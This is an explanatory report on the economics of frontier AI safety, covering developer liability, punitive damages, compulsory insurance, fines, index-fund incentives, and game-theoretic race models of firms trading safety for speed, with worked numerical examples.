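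His model has one developer and several competing firms that use its AI. The developer first chooses how much safety training to do. Each firm then negotiates a fee with the developer, decides how much safety training to add, and chooses how much to produce. The developer's training helps every firm, while a firm's own training helps only that firm. Accidents cost the firms money but do not directly cost the developer anything. The developer gains from safety only because firms will pay more for a safer AI.

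Tsoy finds that the competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the profits of the whole industry, including the developer. A travel agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. The agency gains from winning those customers, but the industry does not, because the rivals lose them.

More investment than the industry would want is not necessarily too much for everyone else. Tsoy therefore uses a second benchmark, market welfare, which adds consumers' gains from buying the product to the industry's profits. The firms invest more than this benchmark recommends only if competition is strong enough. Take five firms, and suppose that doubling the amount of safety training data halves the cost of accidents. Tsoy measures how similar the firms' products are on a scale from 0 to 1. As long as the developer leaves some of the safety work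 to the firms, his formulas give these results:

| Similarity of products | Safety data compared with the level that maximises industry profit | Safety data compared with the level that maximises market welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 53% more | 3% less |
| 0.8 | 91% more | 9% more |

Market welfare leaves out direct harm to consumers from accidents, so even investment above this benchmark could be too low once that harm counts.

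The developer, by contrast, may invest too little by either benchmark. Suppose a safety improvement is worth $10 million to each of five firms, or $50 million in total. If the developer can negotiate only half of that in higher fees, it receives $25 million and turns down an improvement costing $30 million. The firms would be better off sharing the cost, but each negotiates its fee separately, so none arranges it. This shortfall is not certain, because strong competition also makes each firm willing to pay more for safety than the industry gains from it. But the model gives a reason to worry about the developer in particular, whose safety training could help every firm at once.

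Tsoy also considers making the developer legally liable. Moving part of the existing liability from the firms to the developer changes only the fees, because the developer charges more to cover its new costs. Adding new liability increases safety investment if training can prevent most of the accidents. If it can't, the extra cost mainly reduces profits and therefore the money available for safety.

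The fees would give even less protection against a catastrophe. A travel agency pays for a safer chatbot because it expects to lose less money. But it has almost no reason to pay for research that would make a global disaster less likely, because its rivals and everyone else would get the same protection without paying.

### Punitive damages for near misses

The law professor Gabriel Weil has argued for charging developers for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens, because they could never pay for the catastrophe itself. When an AI system causes a small disaster that could easily have been a catastrophe, a court would order the developer to pay for the harm and add punitive damages, an extra sum that reflects the much larger harm the developer risked.

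In the $5 trillion example, the developer could pay for only $1 trillion of the harm. At a 1% yearly chance, the other $4 trillion amounts to $40 billion a year of expected harm that the developer ignores. Suppose there is also a 20% yearly chance of a near miss. Punitive damages of $200 billion per near miss would cost the developer an average of $40 billion a year (20% × $200 billion). If the $10 billion precaution also halved the chance of a near miss, it would save the developer $20 billion in expected punitive damages, in addition to the $5 billion it already saved. The total saving of $25 billion would equal the precaution's value to society and exceed its price, so the developer would buy it. If every rival faced the same rule, none of them would gain as much by cutting safety to get ahead.

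The $200 billion would be hard to calculate. A court would need to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened and decide how many near misses to expect for each catastrophe. If the near miss did only $100 million of damage, the punitive damages would be 2,000 times the victims' losses, and an appeal court would very probably cut them. A wrong estimate could also bankrupt a developer over an incident that was never close to a catastrophe.

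Developers would also have a strong reason to hide near misses, since disclosing a single incident could cost them $200 billion. The proposal depends on small failures happening before large ones and having the same causes. A developer might prevent the kind of failure that courts had already punished but not other kinds that could lead to catastrophe. If the first serious failure were a catastrophe, courts would not have charged any punitive damages before it happened.

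### Compulsory insurance

Insurance lets a firm pay a regular premium to cover a possible loss that it could not pay itself. But a judgment-proof firm has little reason to buy it. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 who insures against $100,000 of liability spends seven-tenths of the premium on losses they would never have paid. For the developer worth $1 trillion, that fraction is four-fifths. Full cover at a fair price would cost it $50 billion a year (1% of $5 trillion), while without insurance it expects to pay only $10 billion a year (1% of $1 trillion).

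A government could therefore make developers buy insurance. This would lead to more care only if the insurer could check what the developer was doing. The table adds the $10 billion cost of the precaution to the expected damages or the premium, assuming strict liability and fairly priced insurance.

| Arrangement | Yearly cost without the precaution | Yearly cost with it | What the developer does |
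|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $10 billion | $15 billion | Declines |
| Full insurance, insurer can check | $50 billion | $35 billion | Takes it |
| Full insurance, insurer cannot check | $50 billion | $60 billion | Declines |

An insurer that cannot check whether the developer has taken the precaution charges the same premium either way, so the developer gains nothing by taking it. Insurance then weakens the incentive, because the developer no longer stands to lose its own $1 trillion. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, also concluded that insurance weakens the incentive when insurers cannot check precautions. He warned that such requirements can keep firms with few assets out of an activity even when their participation would be worthwhile. For AI, that could mean fewer new companies competing with the largest developers.

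The bigger obstacle is that nobody sells enough cover. Trout estimates that a company can buy no more than about $20 billion of cover in total, even with several very large policies. The spare capital of all US property and casualty insurers was about $1.1 trillion, less than a quarter of the harm in the example. Suppose a $20 billion policy paid out only after the developer had lost everything else, which Trout says is the arrangement Weil prefers. At a fair price, the precaution would cut the premium from $200 million to $100 million. The developer would still need another $5 billion of savings before it took the precaution.

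Using figures from mid-2025, Trout also judged that a $20 billion liability was very unlikely to bankrupt Google, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, but could plausibly bankrupt several start-ups. He concluded that, for losses small enough to insure, the judgment-proof problem was not the main weakness in developers' incentives. OpenAI was then worth $300 billion and Anthropic about $60 billion. Each is now worth more than $1 trillion, so both look much more likely to survive a $20 billion loss, although a $5 trillion catastrophe would still bankrupt nearly any frontier developer.

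Trout's case for compulsory insurance therefore rests mostly on what insurers could do besides charging premiums. They could inspect developers, deny cover to careless ones, and fund safety research. US car insurers, for example, fund an institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in crashes. Trout favours a single specialised insurer covering the few largest developers for catastrophic risks, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its policyholders. Such an insurer would gain from making every developer safer and would have no stake in which of them won more customers. He would bar developers from meeting the requirement through a captive, an insurer that a company owns and uses to cover itself.

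Insurers do not always do this work well. Trout cites critics who found that some insurers set prices too low to win business, or helped clients avoid liability by ticking boxes and hiding information. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, although it did not fund the research. His proposal is most convincing as a way to get skilled inspectors into AI companies, but a government could send inspectors itself without first creating an insurer.

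For disasters that no private insurer can cover, Trout suggests that the government could charge developers a premium based on their risk. This could work even for extinction, since the developer would pay beforehand. The premium would amount to a tax on risk, and the government could spend it on safety. But the US terrorism insurance programme is a discouraging precedent, because it charges essentially flat rates, and a developer that paid a flat rate would save nothing by becoming safer.

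### What insurers did in 2025 and 2026

Insurers have responded to AI partly by limiting what they cover. According to Trout, insurance brokers by late 2025 generally expected existing policies to cover most of the AI problems seen so far, such as false output and copyright claims. Few policies mentioned AI, and courts tend to side with the customer where the wording is unclear. Insurers had already learned from "silent cyber" in the 2010s, when some discovered that their ordinary property policies exposed them to losses from computer attacks.

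Insurers began writing more AI exclusions into their policies during 2025. In November, the insurance data company Verisk was preparing new exclusions for generative AI (which produces text, images or code) in general liability policies, which cover injury and property damage to others. Some insurers instead started to offer cover specifically for AI.

Catastrophes were mostly uninsured even before these changes. Trout says that existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also limit the payment for any single mistake. Under a policy that pays up to $5 million per claim, the insurer would pay at most $5 million in total for a data breach that leads to 50 lawsuits. By October 2026, Anthropic had warned investors in its prospectus that insurers may not be able to cover its potential liability, according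 to CNA.

Insurance exclusions have different effects on moderate and catastrophic harm. If a rich developer loses its cover for a $50 million accident, it must pay the whole bill, which gives it more reason to prevent the accident. If it loses its cover for a $5 trillion catastrophe, its loss is still capped at its assets, and the victims receive less. An exclusion also means that no insurer charges a premium for the harm, so the developer cannot save on premiums by reducing the risk.

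### Fines

A fine can punish a developer for skipping a precaution even if no one has been hurt. The developer can pay the fine out of normal revenue, whereas damages for a catastrophe could be more than it can pay. In principle, a fine could even discourage a developer from risking extinction.

The fine has to be large enough to make skipping a precaution unprofitable. The precaution in the $5 trillion example costs the developer $5 billion a year more than it saves. If a regulator has a 50% chance each year of catching a developer that skips it, the fine must exceed $10 billion. A $1 million fine would add only $500,000 to the expected cost of skipping it. A fine of 3% of revenue would be about $2 billion for Anthropic at its third-quarter rate, a fifth of what is needed. Fines also deter less if a company treats them as a normal cost of business, so a regulator may need the power to stop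 a release as well.

A regulator can fine a firm only for breaking a rule, and few such rules exist. Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that most efforts to manage AI risk were voluntary, although a few jurisdictions were beginning to turn some practices into legal requirements. A regulator also has to know which precautions work. In the example, everyone knows that the precaution halves the risk, but perhaps nobody knows how well a precaution works for a new AI model.

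In Tsoy's model, larger fines for accidents increase safety investment but reduce profits, which could slow AI adoption. If a rule is too strict, the developer may leave the market. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, which makes fines look more effective than they would be in practice. For catastrophic risk, though, lower profits are not obviously a defect, because a system whose risks outweigh its benefits should become unprofitable.

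### Whether index-fund owners would want safety

Investors who buy index funds own a little of almost every large company. These funds hold shares in every company in a market index, such as the S&P 500, which covers about 500 large US companies. A catastrophe caused by one AI developer would also hurt the rest of these investors' portfolios, so one might expect them to insist on safety even where the developer alone would not.

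The arithmetic partly supports this. Suppose half of the $5 trillion harm falls on other listed companies, and they receive half of the $1 trillion that the bankrupt developer pays out. Listed companies as a group lose $2.5 trillion, get back $0.5 trillion and lose the $1 trillion developer, for a net loss of $3 trillion. The $10 billion precaution saves them an expected $15 billion a year (0.5% of $3 trillion). A fund that owned 1% of every listed company would pay $100 million for the precaution and save $150 million. It would gain as long as more than a quarter of the harm fell on other listed companies.

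But the same investors also profit from fast AI progress. CNA reported that about 44% of the value of an S&P 500 fund depends on how well AI does. For someone with $100,000 in such a fund, that is about $44,000, and a safety delay that cut the value of that part by 2% would cost them $880. If a catastrophe would wipe out half of the fund, reducing its yearly chance by half a percentage point would save them $250 a year on average. It would take about three and a half years of lower risk to make up for the delay. An owner who counts only money might sensibly support a cheap precaution but oppose a long pause.

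Fund managers have even less reason to act. If a manager charges 0.05% of assets a year, the fund's $50 million net gain from the precaution adds about $25,000 a year to the manager's fees. That would hardly pay for one specialist to study a developer's safety plans. Rival funds that did nothing would benefit equally from the lower risk.

Even a determined index fund might be unable to change a developer's decisions. Anthropic's founders can outvote all its other shareholders on most matters, and OpenAI's shares are not listed. Index funds could put more pressure on Google or Microsoft, but they would still have to persuade those companies to give up revenue.

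Owning every company raises the limit on an investor's losses from the value of one firm to the value of the whole portfolio, but does not remove it. The US stock market is worth roughly $75 trillion. If each of eight billion lives counted for just $1 million, extinction would cost $8,000 trillion, and the market's value would be less than 1% of that. Index-fund owners also want to stay alive, so they may want far more safety than these figures suggest. That gives them a reason to vote or campaign for regulation as citizens, but a fund manager who looks only at financial returns will not take their wish to survive into account.

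### How much safety would be worth buying

Economists often measure the value of safety by asking what people would pay for a small reduction in their own risk of dying. Suppose each American would pay $1,000 a year to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of death that year. That values each prevented death at $10 million, close to the figures US agencies use to judge safety rules. To about 340 million Americans, cutting the yearly chance of extinction by one in 10,000 would be worth $340 billion a year, or about 1% of US output. A developer worth $1 trillion that counted only its own financial loss would pay at most $100 million for the same reduction.

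The $340 billion counts only Americans alive today. Including people in other countries or future generations would raise it, perhaps greatly. The method also works only for small risks, because at the same rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death would be worth $100,000 a year to each person, more than most people earn.

The figure is the value of a reduction in risk, and it should not be read as a budget either, because money may not be able to buy that reduction. Spending $10 billion on research and testing would be a very good bargain if it achieved the full reduction. If $500 billion achieved only half of it, society should spend the money on something else or look for a cheaper way to reduce the risk, such as delaying the most dangerous systems.

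## How competition trades safety for speed

A developer with no rivals could take as long as it liked over safety, and waiting would only delay its revenue. If it has rivals, one of them may take the prize while it waits. Economists study this with race models, in which rivals weigh safety against speed as they compete to be first. They look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own. Every player can still do badly in an equilibrium, because a better outcome may require several of them to change at once.

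### Rivals, enmity and information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a widely cited model in which n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to be any value between 0 and a maximum μ. Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is high, capability mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by skipping precautions.

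A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the team's "enmity" towards that rival. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. A firm that cared only about profit and would be worthless if it lost the race would have an e close to 1. Owning part of a rival lowers enmity. Google has a large stake in Anthropic, so it should mind losing to Anthropic somewhat less than losing to OpenAI.

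Suppose none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. With enmity e, winning is worth se more to the team than losing, so the expected gain is seε/μ. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en), so the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. With μ = 1 and full enmity (e = 1), the risk is 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

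Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. With μ = 2, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

In this model, the risk of disaster rises with the number of rivals and the enmity between them. It also rises when firms know each other's capabilities, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the level of enmity, e. At full enmity (e = 1), a lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% risk of disaster.

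Adding rivals can reduce the risk. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

The teams in this model choose only once, so they cannot watch each other and slow down together. One of them always builds the AI, so they cannot all decide that the project is too dangerous to finish.

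### Racing for a prize that is not worth having

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the chance of "doom" but delays AGI. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

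They also find that when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, firms race even though they expect to lose from somebody achieving AGI. Below that level, firms expect to gain.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose the first firm to build AGI safely wins 1,000, every firm loses 400 in a disaster, and the risk of disaster is 30%. With n equally matched firms, each expects 0.7 × 1,000 ÷ n − 0.3 × 400, or 700/n − 120. Five firms expect to gain 20 each, but six expect to lose about 3 each. As more firms enter, each firm's chance of winning falls, while its loss in a disaster stays the same. In the full model, the risk also rises with the number of firms, which lowers each firm's expected payoff further.

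If one of the six withdrew and the other five carried on at the same risk, it would still face an expected loss of 120 and would have no chance of the prize. It does better to stay in and lose 3. In an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda likewise argues that a catastrophe would hit firms whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer if there are fewer firms than the critical number, but more dangerous if there are more. This is probably because faster progress changes what a firm can expect if it doesn't hurry. In the example, each firm expects 230 from AGI if there are two firms, and −50 if there are ten. Suppose AGI is far enough away that discounting halves these values, to 115 and −25. If extra resources bring AGI close enough that discounting leaves 80% of the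 original values, they become 184 and −40.

Winning immediately would be worth 700 − 120 = 580 to any of these firms. With two firms, the advantage of winning immediately over carrying on falls from 465 to 396, so each has less reason to hurry and can put more of its new resources into safety. With ten firms, the advantage rises from 605 to 620. Each firm fears the arrival of AGI, but AGI is now coming sooner anyway, so going slowly offers less protection.

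Limiting access to computing power could reduce risk in a crowded market but increase it in a concentrated one. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, and she and her colleagues also see merit in a government project that puts safety ahead of speed. But nobody has measured the critical number of competitors for the real industry. It depends on how large the prize is, how bad ruin would be and how effective safety work is, all of which are guesses. A government therefore can't tell from the model whether giving today's frontier developers more computing power would help or hurt.

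### How much time a race could cost

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to estimate how much faster rival labs develop AI than they would under a common rule. It studies a "takeoff" that starts with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. It estimates that three racing labs would complete the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximise the labs' joint payoff, the takeoff would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%.

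Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they are not findings. He then fitted the strength of competition so that racing labs would go at the scenario's speed. His model is more useful for separating two causes of haste. One is an externality, since each lab bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. The other is the contest for the prize.

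A lab in his model discounts the future by 0.25% a month. If it bore all the danger, it would accept a month's delay that lowered cumulative hazard (the monthly risks added together) by at least 0.0025. As one of three labs, it counts only a third of the danger, so it requires a reduction three times as large, 0.0075. At racing speed, a month's delay would lower cumulative hazard by 0.083, eleven times what the lab requires. Ignoring the other two-thirds of the danger therefore can't fully explain why the lab refuses to slow down, and the rest of the explanation must be its fear of losing the prize.

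How much each cause contributes depends on which one Gan removes first. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the extra probability of catastrophe if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, and 44% if that chance is 25%. If this is roughly right, making developers pay for harm to outsiders would solve only part of the problem.

Devoting more resources to safety without slowing down also removes only part of the risk. In Gan's model, labs normally use 5% of their computing power for safety. Making every lab use 25% would lower the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 54%.

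Open publication would do much better. If every lab published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and Gan finds that all of them would slow to the coordinated pace. But he counts only the danger that AI escapes its developers' control, and publishing everything would help people who want to misuse AI. In practice, labs also publish late and leave things out.

### The cancellation effect

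*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) argues that the prospect of a worse disaster does not make firms in a race more careful. Suppose two firms can each deploy a powerful AI now. The first to deploy wins a prize of 100 if its AI is safe, but each firm loses 1,000 if it is unsafe. The chance that the AI is unsafe is 20%, whichever firm deploys it.

If a firm deploys, its expected payoff is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −120. If it lets its rival deploy instead, its expected payoff is −0.2 × 1,000 = −200, because it shares the ruin but gets none of the prize. So the firm deploys, even though it expects a loss.

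Now suppose ruin costs each firm 10,000. Deploying is worth −1,920 and letting the rival deploy is worth −2,000, so deploying is still better by 80. The expected cost of ruin is the same either way, so it cancels out of the comparison. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

He then compares two thresholds for the prize. Suppose deployment costs 20. A firm would rather deploy than let its rival do so once the prize exceeds 25, since 0.8 × 25 = 20. If the alternative were that nobody deployed, it would deploy only for a prize above 275. Tan calls the range between 25 and 275 the "suicide region". If ruin cost 10,000, the range would extend from 25 to 2,525. A worse disaster raises only the upper threshold, so it widens the range in which firms deploy at an expected loss.

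A firm that thinks it is safer than its rival has even more reason to go first. If it puts its own risk at 15% and the rival's at 20%, deploying is worth 0.85 × 100 − 150 = −65 (again ignoring the deployment cost), against −200 for letting the rival deploy. Of the 135-point difference, 50 comes from the firm's belief that it is less likely to cause a disaster. Tan calls this the "saviour premium", and it grows with the cost of ruin. Both firms can believe they are the safer one, though at most one can be right. He sees the same reasoning in how Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have justified their work.

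The cancellation depends on the risk staying at 20% when the firm holds back. If holding back instead lowers the total risk to 10%, perhaps because the rival then takes more time over testing, it is worth −100, which is better than the −120 from deploying. In general, the firm holds back if doing so lowers the risk by more than 8 percentage points (80 ÷ 1,000). If any deployment still carries a 20% risk, the firm would hold back if there were more than a 40% chance that the rival wouldn't deploy either.

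The size of the disaster now matters a great deal. If ruin meant a loss of 10,000, cutting the total risk by 0.8 percentage points would be enough to make the firm hold back. The cancellation effect therefore holds for a firm that has no influence on the total risk, but when the loss is large enough, even a little influence can be reason to forgo the prize.

Tan also predicts that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI disaster, would not slow the race by itself. If it convinced both firms that the risk was 40%, deploying would be worth −340 and letting the rival deploy −400, so they would still race. But a warning shot might also make each firm expect the other to stop, which would change the calculation. Tan accepts that a warning shot could slow the race if it led governments to change the payoffs.

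### When restraint is stable

Tan's example compares deploying with letting the rival deploy. The table adds the case where both firms hold back and nothing happens. It shows one firm's payoff. If both firms try to deploy, each has an equal chance of winning.

| | Rival holds back | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| Firm holds back | 0 | −200 |
| Firm deploys | −120 | −160 |

A firm should deploy if it expects its rival to deploy, and hold back if it expects its rival to hold back, because in the second case holding back gives it 0 and deploying gives it −120. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Both firms prefer mutual restraint, but each needs to believe that the other will hold back.

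In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, even though both would be better off cooperating. The same race becomes a prisoner's dilemma if the risk is 5%. Deploying alone is then worth 95 − 50 = 45, which is better than 0, so a firm does better by deploying even if its rival promises to hold back.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, gives the level of risk at which one game turns into the other. If W is the value of winning and D is the harm from doom, the threshold is a W ÷ (W + D) chance of doom. When doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, that is 10%. In the example above, it is 100 ÷ 1,100, or about 9%. The harm from losing to a rival does not affect this threshold, because a player deciding whether to break mutual restraint is choosing between gambling on a win at the risk of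 doom and leaving things as they are.

A commenter objected that winning could matter as much as avoiding doom, or more. For example, a leader might hope that powerful AI would save him from dying of old age. If W and D were equal, the crossover would be 50%.

For a firm that counts only money, the crossover could be even higher. A judgment-proof developer worth $1 trillion would count a catastrophe as only a $1 trillion loss. If it is racing for a $4 trillion prize, the crossover is 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 80%. Below that risk, it would break a mutual pause if it could get away with it. The crossover is much lower for executives who also value their own or other people's lives. Restraint therefore depends largely on motives other than profit.

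*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, finds a similar dividing line in a model of two countries, though the same logic can apply to firms. Each country chooses normal or accelerated development. The first to build AGI gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If only one accelerates, the slower country still wins with probability x, below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c.

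The table shows one player's expected payoff for a small and a large shared cost when A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.2.

| | c = 10 | c = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither accelerates | 60 | 60 |
| Only this player accelerates | 74 | 44 |
| Only the rival accelerates | 26 | −4 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 20 |

With the small cost, accelerating is always better, so the players end up with 50 each instead of the 60 they could have had. With the large cost, neither player wants to accelerate first. The threshold cost is c = (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 0.3 × 80 = 24.

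If the rival accelerates, the shared loss cancels out in this table, as it does in Tan's model. A player then gains 24 by accelerating too, because it will suffer the shared loss either way. That loss deters a player only while its rival is still going slowly. Tan explains the disagreement in much the same way. He writes that Abraham and colleagues describe a choice made before the race begins, whereas in his model the rival is already racing.

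The main question is therefore whether a firm can affect what its rivals do. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, which would mean that holding back makes them somewhat less likely to. In Gan's model, when one lab slows to the coordinated pace, its rivals slow only part of the way. The number of rivals also matters, because if two firms hold back and a third goes ahead, the two do not get the 0 in the first table.

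The RAND model also includes the money that players earn before AGI arrives. If AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round, those earnings can determine whether restraint is stable. With c = 10 and a 90% chance that AGI will not arrive in a given round, restraint is stable if going slowly earns a player at least 1.6 more per round than being the only one to accelerate. If that chance falls to 50%, going slowly has to earn at least 14 more. Anthropic's reliance on frequent new models suggests that developers earn less by going slowly.

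### What firms need to know about each other

Even firms that would stop if their rivals stopped may keep racing because they cannot tell what their rivals are doing. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms whose development work risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. Once a firm stops, it cannot restart. Suppose another month of work would permanently raise a firm's profits by 3% if its rival stood still. The firm continues if that month carries a 2% risk of disaster, but at 4% it would rather stop, provided the rival stops too.

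If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where the risk outweighs the gain, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and stop too. But racing until disaster can become an equilibrium if firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, or if a firm thinks its rival may be the kind that never stops. If trust is low enough, disaster is certain in every equilibrium. When trust is moderate, better monitoring can do harm, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

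A second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models firms that can pause and restart AI development while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster is possible only when AI capabilities are ahead of safety. Suppose each firm's profits would grow by 10% a year if both raced, and safety advances at 60% of the speed at which capabilities advance in a race. If the firms kept pace with safety, their profits would grow by 6% a year and they would run no risk of disaster. They would give up 4 percentage points of growth, so both would do better by keeping pace with safety if the risk of disaster from racing is above 4% a year.

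That does not guarantee they will pace. At low hazards, racing is an equilibrium and pacing is not. At intermediate hazards either can happen, and at high hazards only pacing remains an equilibrium. These firms care only about profit, so the result is more hopeful than the 80% crossover suggests. The results differ because each firm in this model can respond to what the other does, and a firm that rushes ahead may not keep its lead for long.

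Secrecy weakens this because a firm that can develop a model internally for months before anyone sees it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found instead that information makes a race more dangerous, because the teams in their model choose once and can use information only to decide how much safety to give up. Firms that keep watching each other can also use it to check that a rival has slowed down.

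### Why a firm may sincerely ask for rules

A company can call for regulation without hypocrisy while spending billions on the thing it wants regulated. In the RAND example with the small shared cost, both players accelerate and each gets 50. A player that slowed down alone would get 26, but a rule that slowed both would give it 60, so it should refuse to slow down alone and support a rule that binds everyone. Bueno de Mesquita likewise says in the Harris School of Public Policy article that firms may want common rules because these relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety.

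Executives' statements fit this pattern. In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. According to Fudenberg and Koh, he answered "I think so", and Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Several executives called for a slower pace again in September.

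A firm might also want rules for less admirable reasons. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics see government intervention as a way to protect established companies and their profits. We can't tell from the race models which motive a firm has, since limiting the number of firms could make the race safer and the remaining firms richer. The kind of rule a firm supports is better evidence. Limiting how fast the leading developers can advance burdens those developers, whereas an expensive licence mostly burdens companies that have not yet entered.

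Even firms that sincerely want rules might ask for ones that are too weak. The common rule in Gan's model maximises what the labs stand to gain, leaving out customers and everyone else a catastrophe would harm. Firms that could coordinate perfectly would stop taking risks that were bad for them as a group, but they would have no financial reason to avoid risks that benefited them and harmed the public.

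### Paying in advance and sharing the prize

Tan proposes two ways to change the payoffs. The first is to impose a cost on whichever firm deploys first but not on its rival, so that the cost no longer cancels out between them. Courts may be unable to collect after a catastrophe, so the firm would have to hand over the money beforehand, either to an independent custodian or through a catastrophe bond (a security whose holders lose money if a stated event happens). The firm would get its deposit back once the AI proved safe.

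He calculates that the deposit should be twice what ruin would cost each firm, or 2,000 in the example. The deploying firm would then have to weigh both firms' losses against its own gain from winning. A smaller deposit could work too. With a prize of 100 and a deployment cost of 20, a firm gains 60 by deploying before its rival. If it lost its deposit in the 20% of cases where the AI was unsafe, any deposit above 300 would make it prefer to let the rival go first. If the rival had to post the same deposit, neither would want to go first.

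Tan gives two different triggers for forfeiting the deposit. In his equations, the firm loses it only if the AI turns out to be unsafe. In his text, he says the firm should lose it for deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. The second trigger makes the penalty for uncertified deployment certain, so in the example a deposit above 60 would be enough to deter it, and the full amount would fall from 2,000 to 400.

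Either version needs certifiers who can tell whether an AI is safe before it is widely used, and laws that reach every serious competitor. Real companies also could not afford the full deposit. If ruin would cost a developer its entire $1 trillion value, it would have to post $2 trillion. Tan acknowledges that the full amount is impossible for a global catastrophe and treats the result as a reason to require as much as firms can afford. He also counts only the two competitors' losses, so even the full deposit is far too small once the rest of the world's losses are included.

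His second remedy is to share the prize through a "windfall clause", a commitment to give away part of any extraordinary profits from AI. Here, some of the money would go to the firm that lost the race. If the loser receives 37.5% of the prize in the example, it expects 0.375 × 80 = 30 and the winner expects 0.625 × 80 − 20 = 30, so neither gains by going first. To remove the suicide region for every size of prize, the loser would have to receive about 48%, and the required share approaches half as ruin becomes worse.

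Sharing the prize also makes the race in Armstrong and colleagues' model safer, since it works like lower enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause (2021)* applies their idea of enmity to firms that might commit to sharing. With two fully hostile teams, μ = 1 and no information about capability, the risk of disaster is 50%. If the winner gives the loser a quarter of the prize, each team chooses a safety level of 75%, and the risk falls to 25%.

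Prize-sharing requires less knowledge of the technology than certification does, but it works only if firms believe that the winner will pay. A company that had just built the most powerful technology in history might be able to ignore its contract, and in a race between countries no court could enforce it. Firms would also have to sign while each still thought it might lose, because a clear leader would have nothing to gain from sharing. Sharing lowers the winner's return on investment, so investors who are paying for a small chance of an enormous prize would have reason to object.

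## Whether firms can forecast when powerful AI will arrive

In race models, how fast a firm should go depends partly on how close powerful AI is, which real firms have to estimate. Their methods work best for narrow technical questions over the next few months, but a firm deciding how much to spend on safety, or whether to build a data centre, needs to forecast several years ahead.

### Scaling laws and compute plans

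A scaling law is a formula that relates the resources used to train AI models to how well the models perform. The usual measure of performance is "loss", which is how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. A developer trains several small models, fits a curve to their results, and extends the curve to estimate how well a larger model will perform before paying to train it. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove is proportional to 1 ÷ C^0.05, where C is the amount of computing. Ten times as much computing then lowers that part by 11%, and a hundred times as much lowers it by 21%.

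But customers care about whether a model can do useful work, such as a company's accounts, and no formula gives the loss at which it will be able to. Scaling laws for initial training also leave out what developers do to a model afterwards. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from this later work, such as refining a model for particular tasks or letting it use more computing power to work out an answer.

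A firm can estimate when it will reach a given level of "effective" compute from the chips and electricity it expects to have each year, the share it will use for training, and the likely improvement in algorithms. If it triples its training compute every year, and better algorithms double what each unit of compute achieves, its effective compute grows sixfold a year and reaches 100 times today's level in 2.6 years. If construction delays mean that training compute only doubles each year, reaching that level takes 3.3 years.

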